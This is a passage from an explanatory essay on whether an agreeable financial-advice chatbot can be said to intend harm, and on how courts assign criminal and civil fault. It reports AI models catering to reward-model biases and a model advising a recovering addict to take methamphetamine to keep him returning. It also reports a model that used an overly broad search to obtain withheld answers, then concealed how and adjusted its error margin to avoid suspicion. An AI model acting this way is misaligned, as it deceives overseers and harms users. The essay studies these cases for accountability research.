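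The two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the user is right, so the later layers may represent only that a claim is false, and not that the model is being sycophantic. In Mara's case, such a finding would not explain why the chatbot praised her plan. It would still matter, because praising a plan while representing it as unsound would be worse than praising it without having detected a problem.

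A vector that reduces sycophancy may not reveal its cause either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector in one open model, Gemma, and 98% as much in another, Qwen. A company could make Mara's chatbot more critical by shifting it towards the role of a judge without learning why it had been uncritical.

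### Does the model predict the user's reaction?

There is much less evidence about predictions than about user traits. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used probes on a model's activations to identify whether someone in a conversation had been persuaded, what strategy was used, and what personality the person had. The probes could often locate the turn at which persuasion succeeded or failed. This suggests that models represent persuasion in a conversation they have read, but not that they predict it before choosing a reply.

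In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found something closer to a forecast in the small open model Qwen3-8B. Their data were 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule and the user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. They used the activations before and after the assistant satisfied the rule to derive a direction that tracks whether things are going well. On mathematics problems, raising the activations along this direction made the model persist with its current approach, and lowering them made it stop and reconsider.

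Preference training changed this internal estimate. After the researchers trained copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list, that word had the highest value on the list in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. If thumbs-up clicks had a similar effect on Mara's chatbot, encouraging her might have registered internally as success. But the direction measures the model's confidence in its own course, not what a user will think or do. Raising the value of a word in the user's message also did not make the model choose that word more often.

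### Replies selected for an expected reward

Some experiments show a model choosing its reply because of an expected consequence, though the consequence is a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after telling it in hidden instructions that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

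The researchers used their models for translating activations into words and back. They took the description at the end of the reward rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the running model. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The user's request had not changed, so the model's choice depended partly on what it represented as the consequence of each answer. But the prompt had stated the reward as a formula, and the researchers found the model's behaviour brittle in this experiment.

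Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with a more general aim. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They had then rewarded it for catering to some of these biases. It began to cater to others as well, though it had never been rewarded for doing so. For example, after writing a poem, it added a rhyme about the poem.

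Features for the reward models' biases were active in all 100 short dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Suppressing these features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. By contrast, training had rewarded chocolate directly, and when a user asked for the best soup ingredient, most of the influence towards "chocolate" bypassed these features. Suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

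The rhyme was therefore largely a means of getting a high score from the reward model, while chocolate had become largely a habit. Mara's transcript cannot show whether a behavior is a means or a habit, but here researchers could distinguish the two inside a single network. They had the advantage of knowing the aim, because other researchers had put it there. That aim also concerned only the model's score, and the model had no evident aim for the person asking about soup.

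### Internal signs of concealment

Developers have begun to look for unplanned aims in commercial models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that during training it tracked internal features that represent concepts such as deception. It flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, discarded those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and had staff review the most worrying of the rest.

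In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. The model then submitted the answer without saying how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". At that point, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

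This comes closer to Mara's case than the soup does, because the model chose the margin for the impression it would make on a reader. The internal evidence also shows that the model began innocently and continued less innocently, which a transcript might not show. But the activity of those features alone does not show that they caused the choice, and Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version. The model was also hiding a shortcut, which is different from moving someone towards an outcome.

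*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) adds causal evidence. It found that, well before the decisive act, a model's activations predicted whether it would be honest or deceptive, and that changing those activations made honesty more likely. Even so, an internal state that precedes a lie might represent the lie, the incentive to tell it or the kind of situation in which people lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also examines internal signals during deception, but warns against treating them as direct measures of belief, intention or causal mechanism.

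### Plans that the model writes down

Written reasoning is easier to read than activations. The model trained by Williams and colleagues wrote that it needed to keep Pedro, a recovering addict, coming back, and then advised him to take methamphetamine. This sentence of reasoning shows that the model can connect a reply to its effect on the user. It may also influence the reply, because the model computes later words partly from earlier ones.

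*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this influence by interrupting a model's reasoning at 240 points and adding a sentence. When the sentence endorsed the action the model already favoured, the average probability of that action rose from 0.757 to 0.989. A neutral sentence changed the favoured action in 9.6% of cases. Sentences endorsing the second most likely action had less effect later in the reasoning, possibly because the model had largely settled on an action by then.

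But a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers and the models wrote explanations justifying those answers. It points out that the model must already have been considering the answer when it began to explain. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be evidence of the answer the model was working towards, though not of why it was doing so.

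Asking the model afterwards has a similar weakness. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced a Claude model to give a random word as its answer, and it typically said this had been an accident. When they also planted the concept of that word in its earlier activations, it said it had meant to give the word. The model's reports of intention therefore depend on something internal, but they can be false.

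A stated plan to influence a user is still a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one shows little. Investigators can edit the plan to test whether it led to the recommendation. They could replace the sentence about keeping Pedro coming back with one saying that he will return whatever the advice, and let the model continue. If it still recommended the drug, the original sentence was probably not the reason. The model had learned to encourage such users without a scratchpad, so it may have been rationalising a habit.

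This kind of test may be easier to run on some assistants. The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) writes out the user's likely response to a draft, such as a correction or a request for clarification, and can revise the draft before showing it. An investigator could replace the predicted response with a different one and see how that affects the next draft.

### An experiment on Mara's chatbot

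Mara's chatbot did not write out any such predictions, so investigators would have to change them inside the model. They could return to the moment after she objected to the warning about the written agreement, keep all her messages, and alter only the activations that represented her likely reaction. They would also check that the model's representation of Mara herself had stayed the same. The table gives invented figures for how often two systems would then repeat the warning.

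| Model's picture of Mara | Expected reaction to the warning | Matching system | System seeking a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants approval | Stops writing | 10% | 10% |
| Wants approval | Keeps writing | 10% | 70% |
| Wants blunt advice | Stops writing | 70% | 10% |
| Wants blunt advice | Keeps writing | 70% | 70% |

Mara's transcript belongs in the top row, where the systems behave alike. They behave differently when the expected reaction is the only thing changed. A system that encouraged everyone out of habit would stay near 10% in all four rows.

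A change in the advice would show that a prediction about Mara helped select it, but not that the model had an aim that disregarded her reasons. A good adviser might also hold back a warning if he expected it to end the conversation before he could explain it. The investigators would need to compare two more cases in which the model predicts that Mara will keep writing, but predicts that she will understand the risk in only one. A good adviser would repeat the warning more often when he expected her to understand it, while a system that aimed only to keep her writing would have no reason to do so. The investigators could test for an aim concerning her money by changing whether the model predicts that she will invest.

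Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a chatbot's advice, and it would be hard to do. Researchers have not isolated a representation of a user's predicted reaction, and when they edit a model's representation of one user trait, they often disturb others. The prediction might also be spread over many words and layers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change a planned rhyme in Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded only about half the time.

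Mara's two weeks of conversation add another difficulty. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention that made a model more likely to answer yes to questions in an empty context. For questions about chakras, it had opposite effects in an empty context and in the middle of a long conversation. Investigators would therefore have to calibrate their interventions on Mara's own transcript.

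Tools that describe activations in words could help to find the prediction, but their descriptions include invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that under the standard method, further training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had fabricated something without saying so. The descriptions became better at this early in training, but long training sometimes made them worse.

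### Misread concepts and missed aims

A model's concepts may not correspond to ours. It might have no state that means "Mara will stop writing", only a vaguer one that occurs when a conversation is about to go badly. The experiment would still work, because it depends on what the state does. If altering the state changed both the model's forecast of Mara's next message and its advice, but not its answers about who she is, the state would be close enough to a prediction for this purpose.

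Labels are a more serious problem, because one feature can have several meanings. The "strategic manipulation" feature in Mythos Preview also became active when the model searched its files for the scoring criteria, although there was nobody to manipulate. The effects of changing a feature's strength can be just as confusing. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched for passwords less, often because it refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced these searches, apparently because the idea of searching for passwords no longer came up.

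Investigators can guard against this by predicting an intervention's effect in advance and ruling out cruder explanations. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" might merely have made the word "mouse" more likely. Changing "reward" to "penalty" is better evidence that the researchers had understood the representation, because it led to odd numbers even though neither word names one.

Finding no aim does not show that there is none. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Suppose a method detects a real aim 25% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there is none. A negative result would then lower a 50% probability of an aim only to 44%, because it multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. If the method detected a real aim 90% of the time, the same result would lower the probability to about 10%.

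Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting aims in models and asking others to find them. Automated investigators were better at explaining the model that favored chocolate when they had descriptions of its activations. But planted aims may be unusually easy to find. That model's training documents spelled out the biases it came to serve, so it already had a concept of them that investigators could discover. An aim that developed from training on users' thumbs-up clicks might not have a corresponding concept in the model.

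## Who can have a guilty mind when an AI system causes harm?

Even if investigators found an aim inside Mara's chatbot, prosecutors would have to show that a person or a company had the required mens rea, or guilty mind, because criminal courts judge the defendant's mind and software cannot be a defendant. Mara is more likely to sue than to see anyone prosecuted, but criminal law is still relevant because it has the most detailed scale of mental fault and most proposals about AI and intention start from it.

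### Four grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, defines four grades in section 2.02. For a harmful result, they are:

- **Purpose:** it is the person's "conscious object" to cause the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
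- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care.

Purpose roughly corresponds to direct intent, and knowledge to indirect intent. In Ashton's example, a bomber who wants the insurance money destroys a plane purposely and kills its passengers knowingly.

Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the risk. When a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only where the legislature has said so.

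The grades apply separately to each material element of an offence, which can be the conduct, the circumstances or the result. Bad advice is not usually a crime, but a hypothetical statute could prohibit causing serious financial loss by misleading advice. Someone could give the advice purposely, know that it was misleading and be only reckless about the loss.

### The chatbot's state of mind

Under the Code, a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or unincorporated association, and an "act" is a bodily movement. So Mara's chatbot could not be guilty under the imagined statute. Several proposals still depend on whether its state could fit one of the grades.

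Neither purpose nor knowledge applies to the loss itself in any of the three histories. No aim the chatbot might have had required Mara to lose her savings, and the loss was never practically certain.

Recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a risk, might fit if the model represented the risk from the missing agreement while it wrote the later replies. Nobody can show that a language model meets this condition if "consciously" requires subjective experience, but internal evidence could show it if the word requires only that the model had the information and gave the advice regardless.

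Negligence doesn't require awareness of a risk, but it does require the ability to notice one. A pocket calculator lacks that ability, so it is never negligent. The chatbot is different, since it listed the missing agreement on the first day. Its later replies were worse than a competent adviser's would have been, whichever history is true. But the Code's standard is that of a reasonable person in the actor's situation, and there is no settled standard for a reasonable chatbot. Calling the chatbot negligent mostly means that it was a poor product, which raises the question of whether the companies that made and sold it were at fault.

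### What the developer knew, and when

Suppose that the chatbot dropped its warning out of habit, and that its developer discovered the habit gradually.

When the company releases the model in January, nobody there knows that it drops warnings when users object. The company is at most negligent, and only if a reasonable developer would have tested for this.

In March, an internal test shows that the model drops an important warning in 30% of conversations after the user objects, and the testers tell their managers. The company is now aware of the risk, but recklessness also requires disregarding it, so the company is not yet reckless if it starts work on a fix and alerts the businesses that use the model.

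In April, the managers decide to leave the model as it is because users like it. If the risk is substantial and nothing justifies it, this is recklessness, even though nobody at the company has heard of Mara.

The managers' fault might even amount to knowledge. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask the chatbot about investing their savings, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious loss because of a missing warning. The chance that at least one person suffers such a loss is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. The managers can be practically certain that their decision will cause somebody a serious loss, though not that Mara will suffer one. But the planners of a very large bridge can be almost as certain that a worker will die building it, and few people would say that they kill knowingly. Recklessness better describes harm that is almost certain to happen to someone but not to any particular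 person, because its definition, unlike that of knowledge, allows for justified risks.

Juries may set the bar higher than this reasoning suggests. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. By contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. The state's supreme court later explained that the murder charge required awareness of endangering another person's life. Thirty complaints from users who had lost savings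 after the chatbot dropped a warning would resemble the warnings to Knoller, and would be much stronger evidence of awareness than a published paper on sycophancy in general.

The deployer, a small company in Mara's case, has no access to the training records, but it can read its customers' conversations and complaints. If it only told the model to be friendly, it was probably negligent at worst. If it told the model to promote investments, it acted purposely in encouraging customers to invest and may have been reckless about their losses, a combination close to Baron's account of manipulation.

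A deployer could also use the chatbot to commit fraud. Knowing about the fraud is generally not enough to make the developer an accomplice. Federal prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. They did win convictions against officers of Backpage, a classified advertising website whose staff had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Just Security attributes the difference partly to how closely each company had shaped its services around the crime. By that reasoning, a developer that adds features for pressuring reluctant customers is more likely to be an accomplice than one that sells the same model to everyone.

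### How courts find intentions

Courts infer people's intentions from their actions and the circumstances, since they cannot observe intentions directly. The US Supreme Court accepted such inferences in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a case about the theft of government property. Persistence despite obstacles is one common sign of intention.

Courts have convicted companies of crimes for more than a century, even though companies have no minds. In a 1909 case against the New York Central railroad, the Supreme Court allowed courts to attribute an employee's intention to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court went further and approved adding together what different employees knew, which means courts can treat a company as knowing something that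 no single employee knew.

Suppose a tester at the developer knows that the model drops warnings, and a product manager there knows that thousands of people ask it about their savings. If their knowledge is combined, the company knows both facts. But if the product manager works for the deployer instead, neither company knows both. Splitting a product among several firms can therefore lower the grade of fault for each of them, even if nobody planned it. A company's purpose is also harder to piece together from its employees than its knowledge is, because an aim that no employee has is not obviously the company's aim.

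Under existing doctrine, courts can impute intention only from what a person knew or intended. If the model represented Mara's plan as unsound but no person knew that it was, courts have no human knowledge to impute.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, regard AI programs as agents that create risks on behalf of people but do not have intentions as humans do. They argue that if liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by using AI. They conclude that courts should instead presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care.

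Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law examines a defendant's actual state of mind to protect people's liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats had understood that his messages could frighten people. Without that requirement, fear of prosecution might keep people from lawful speech, but Ayres and Balkin point out that a program cannot be frightened into silence.

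They add that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. If the company would have been liable for careless advice from a human career adviser, it should be liable for the same advice from a chatbot. This argument is persuasive where the chatbot does an adviser's job, but less helpful if the chatbot is more like a friend, since friends rarely have a legal duty to give good career advice.

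Under this approach, Mara would not have to search the model's activations. Her loss was foreseeable, so a court could presume that the program intended it, whichever of the three histories was true. On the question of intent, the court would then treat a system that steered her the same as one that echoed her, but it could still consider the difference when deciding which precautions were reasonable.

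The argument about liberty is weaker for criminal punishment, because an engineer would go to prison, and engineers, unlike programs, can be intimidated. Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. If a careless design were enough to convict an engineer of a crime that requires purpose, the law would lose the distinction that the four grades exist to make.

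### Intent as a legal tool

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that intent was never simply a fact about minds. In contract law, for example, a man who jokingly signed a contract to sell his farm had to go through with the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. On this view, courts use intent to decide who is bound by an agreement, whom to blame and which risks need more attention. The useful question about an AI system is whether treating its conduct as intentional would serve one of these purposes.

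They separate three issues. Status is whether the system is a legal person with rights and duties, which they think it should not be. Attribution is whose conduct the system's behaviour counts as. Governance covers arrangements such as insurance and regulation. A court can attribute a chatbot's behaviour to a company without giving the chatbot legal status, much as it attributes an employee's work to an employer.

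They list five factors that favour treating a system's conduct as intentional:

- The system takes initiative and chooses its own methods.
- It persists towards a goal despite obstacles.
- Its design leads people to rely on it.
- Nobody can explain its behaviour adequately.
- It operates in a risky field or deals with vulnerable people.

Two of the five factors, initiative and persistence, are evidence of something like an intention, while the other three are mainly reasons for holding somebody responsible. For example, a chatbot does not become more purposeful when its developer loses the training records. Gervais and Nay can accept this, because they deny that the factors establish intent in any deeper sense, but readers should not take a high score on all five as evidence of an aim.

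In the first of two experiments, an AI agent had to build a working web server with user authentication despite missing software, permission errors and other faults that the researchers introduced. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. It completed the task most often under the most severe conditions, apparently because they forced it to abandon its first approach.

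In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They reached agreement every time, usually in fewer than half of the permitted rounds. Without being told to, they also invented budget limits and cost constraints to strengthen their positions.

The absence of goal drift in fifty trials is striking, but it cannot rule out occasional drift. If the true rate were 6%, fifty trials would still have a 4.5% chance of showing none. More importantly, the researchers had assigned the goal. Persistence is good evidence of purpose in people because they seldom work hard for something they do not want, but a model trained to finish whatever task it receives will persist at almost anything. The experiments also included no user for the agent to match or steer. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the tests cover selected behaviours in controlled settings, and that the coding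 tool Claude Code designed, ran and provisionally evaluated them with little human direction.

The findings are more useful as evidence of what people knew. A company that has read about agents inventing budget limits cannot easily deny knowing that its own negotiating agent might do so. Gervais and Nay argue that such research therefore moves some cases from negligence towards recklessness.

### The system as evidence about its makers

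In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) develop this use of evidence into a proposed method for courts to "see through" a system to the people behind it. The system's goal-directedness would be evidence of their intent, its ability to predict outcomes evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards evidence of their care. Courts would then trace how each person's choices contributed to the harm. Most of the blame would fall on the user if they had deliberately defeated strong safeguards, and on the developer if a harmless request had set off a known weakness.

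They use "goal-directedness" to mean mainly the reward function and the fine-tuning data, which they describe as the encoded will of the system's creators. A reward for copying protected works would suggest an intention to infringe copyright, while the goal of maximising engagement at all costs would suggest recklessness or negligence. If the developer of Mara's chatbot had trained it on thumbs-up clicks, that might also suggest recklessness or negligence.

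The reward reflects what the developer measured, which can differ from what the developer wanted and from what the model learned. A company may reward approval because it believes that approval indicates good advice, so investigators should find out why the developer chose the reward. Training can also produce goals that nobody chose, so a persistent goal in the finished model is weak evidence of what its developer intended.

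Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of foresight also goes too far in places. They suggest that developers who train on data describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. But a large model's training data describes almost every risk. If this counted as knowledge, developers of large models would count as knowing about nearly all of them, and this grade of fault would no longer distinguish one developer from another. Logged warnings from the system about a particular behaviour are much better evidence, but until somebody reads them, even these show only what the developer should have known.

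In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) present a Functional Intentionality Test to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. The test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight would score about 3.0, the start of the second-highest level.

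They describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated. Human scorers may disagree, and systems may behave differently during testing. The equal weights also allow odd results. A system with no stable purpose could score 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else, which averages 3.2 and puts it above the contract assistant. And because the test measures a general capacity, it could not show whether a chatbot intended Mara to invest.

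Chiappetta and Mahari's claim that intentionality is a design decision is more relevant to fault. Developers choose how much memory, planning and freedom to act a system has, and courts can ask why they made those choices. But Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest reducing a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans, and a chatbot with less foresight might be worse at warning Mara about the risks.

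### Punishing the AI system

Some writers would hold AI systems themselves responsible. In 2010, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability involving AI, one of which makes the system directly liable. Others have suggested making advanced systems legal persons that carry their own insurance, and the European Parliament recommended in 2017 that the EU consider "electronic persons". The best argument for such proposals is that courts can convict a company, which has no mind of its own, so it seems arbitrary to exempt a system that at least plans and adapts.

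Before a mass shooting at Florida State University, the gunman asked ChatGPT about his gun and about when the student union was busiest. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026) expects OpenAI's developers to have a good defence, citing a 1967 California case. The defendant, Lauria, ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his clients were prostitutes, but the court found that he had no stake in their crimes and did not intend to further them. Sheppard therefore suggests prosecuting on the basis of the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still helps. The proposal leaves open whom to punish and how.

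Critics of treating AI systems as legal persons object that the usual punishments would not work. A system without money cannot pay a fine, and prison cannot confine a file that anyone with access can copy. Gervais and Nay observe that an AI system cannot be deterred or shamed. Mukherjee and Chang also report a worry that an AI "person" would absorb responsibility that belongs to its makers.

The comparison with corporations also fails in an important respect, because a chatbot has no human officeholders inside it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through such people. Courts could question, prosecute or replace them. Convicting a corporation puts pressure on the people who can change what it does.

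Courts might still order a company to withdraw or retrain a dangerous model, as a remedy that doesn't require finding the model guilty. Developers can also train a system to respect the law without making it punishable, as *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes for agents that can do things that would be crimes if humans did them. Florida's attorney general has since proposed criminal penalties for the companies behind chatbots (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposed penalties include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

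### Does blaming the model excuse the firm?

If a court accepted that Mara's chatbot had intended her to invest, its developer might say that the model had acted on its own. Whether this excuse worked would depend on whether the court treated the model more like an employee or an outsider. A salesman's intention to cheat a customer does not excuse his employer, and may even be what makes the employer liable. A firm is more likely to escape liability if an outsider deliberately misuses its product in a way the firm could not have foreseen. Courts should compare the model with the salesman, since the developer built it, profits from it and can change it.

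Evidence that the model had developed its own aim could legitimately help a manager answer an accusation of sharing that aim, but not a charge of recklessness if a test had already revealed the aim.

Even if we refuse to attribute intentions to machines, firms may still not be held responsible. After an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. But they charged the safety driver, who had been watching a streaming device and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

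The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a learning machine causes harm that its makers and operators could not predict. If an offence requires purpose and no human acted with that purpose, nobody is guilty of that offence. But somebody may still have been reckless or negligent, so the gap is much smaller than it seems when we look only for purpose.

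If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, Mukherjee and Chang accept that nobody is at fault. This seems right, even though Mara might still deserve compensation. It is more troubling when someone is at fault but nobody can prove it, because two companies each knew half of the facts or because only the developer has the records. Requiring companies to keep records and share test results might solve that problem, but treating the AI system as the guilty party would not.

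### Do fault standards reward developers for not looking?

A developer that tests its model, finds a dangerous behavior and releases the model anyway may be reckless. A competitor that releases a model with the same behavior without testing it may only be negligent, and negligence is often not a crime. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to test.

The Code limits this strategy. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. US courts also treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of the truth, as equivalent to knowledge. A manager who cancels a test because early results look bad therefore gains little legal protection. But the rule applies only to those who already suspect a problem, so it does not cover a company that never did.

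That company can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed storm warnings, and a US appeals court held that an industry's usual practice does not settle what care requires, because a whole industry may lag behind. The same reasoning applies to developers that do not test for sycophancy, especially now that the GPT-4o episode has made the risk widely known. Gervais and Nay go further and suggest that a company's failure to run practicable tests in a high-risk field can support an inference that it was aware of the danger.

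That inference is reasonable when a company had received specific complaints, but hasty when it only chose its tests poorly. A company can also test carefully and get a misleadingly good result because the model recognised the test. If its staff sincerely believed the result, they did not know about the habit. But if they knew that the model often recognised tests, relying on a single good result might be reckless.

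Fault standards therefore reward companies to some extent for not testing their systems, mainly in criminal cases that require awareness. The remedy is to make the failure to test a wrong in itself, and to treat prompt testing and repair as evidence of care. Otherwise, companies will have good reason not to write the documents that would be most informative in a case like Mara's.

### Which evidence supports which grade?

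The table uses the imagined offence of causing financial loss by misleading advice. It shows the highest grade that each kind of evidence could reasonably support, assuming that the evidence is sound and that the advice caused the loss.

| Evidence | Grade it could support | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Training records showing a reward for approval and no check for sycophancy | Negligence about the loss | Developer |
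| Training records showing a reward each time a user invested | Purpose about the investment; recklessness about the loss if staff recognised the risk | Whoever chose the reward |
| Behavioural tests from before the harm, showing dropped warnings | Recklessness, from when decision-makers learned of the results and disregarded them | Developer, or a deployer that received the results |
| Behavioural tests from after the harm, showing the same habit | Negligence, if a reasonable company would have run them earlier | Developer or deployer |
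| Internal evidence that the model pursued the investment | None by itself; recklessness if staff had found it earlier and ignored it | Developer; the model cannot be a defendant |
| Company documents recording a decision to ignore complaints about losses | Recklessness; knowledge if further losses were practically certain | The company that received the complaints |
| Company documents instructing the chatbot to hide risks from customers | Purpose about the misleading advice; usually recklessness about the loss | Usually the deployer |

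## When does the law hold someone liable without proof of intention?

Prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty mind, but regulators and people who sue for compensation often do not. Some rules depend on how a company designed its product, what effect the product had, or what harm the company should have foreseen. Under such rules, Mara might win without showing which of the three histories is true. She would still have to show that the replies caused her loss, and several of the rules give little help to someone who has lost only money.

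### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The words "or the effect" make proof of intention unnecessary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in 2025, set out four conditions, all of which a practice must meet to be banned.

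A company must have put the system on the market, put it into service or used it. Both companies in Mara's case could meet this condition if they operate in the EU. The small company may count as a provider as well as a deployer if it offers the chatbot under its own name.

The system must also use one of the listed techniques. The Commission applies the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. Its examples are the two causes that Carroll and colleagues described: imitation of training data and reward from human feedback. The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. A chatbot that only reflected Mara's excitement might fall under this exception, but one that had learned to encourage people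 because they rewarded it is much closer to the Commission's example of reward from human feedback.

The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The companies would say Mara was informed, because she had read about the missing written agreement on the first day. But the Commission thinks an informed decision also requires understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour, and Mara did not know that her objection had removed the warning. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they may consider a particular person instead when the manipulation is highly personalised.

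Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Financial harm counts, and its severity and permanence matter, so the loss of Mara's savings could qualify. The provider must have been able to foresee the harm, which excludes harm from outside events it could neither foresee nor control.

The Commission's closest example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider failed to take suitable precautions, even if it wanted to make users healthier.

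The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission allows persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as reason, but expects it to be open about the system's objectives, give accurate information and leave people free to judge. Consent can also matter, so a language-learning program may use subliminal techniques if its users understand this and freely agree. Warm encouragement from Mara's chatbot would therefore have been lawful if the chatbot had also kept the risks clear, but encouragement that depended on leaving out a serious risk would be harder to defend.

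National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is partly why the Commission wants the ban read narrowly. A fine would not compensate Mara, who would need a separate claim under other law. The guidelines leave most cases to be assessed individually, so it is hard to predict how an authority would treat a chatbot that was merely too agreeable.

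### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and believed he was in love with one of its characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling contains no findings about what the app did to Sewell.

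Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. US courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. One court, for example, would not apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff said it had distracted a driver, because her complaint was about the app's design, not any ideas in it.

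The *Garcia* court made the same distinction. It treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts had already used this approach for social media, and *Garcia* extended it to chatbots.

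Garcia's negligence claim survived because Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Her claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute also survived. That claim required a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damage, but no intention to deceive. She alleged that characters had insisted they were real people and that her son had believed them.

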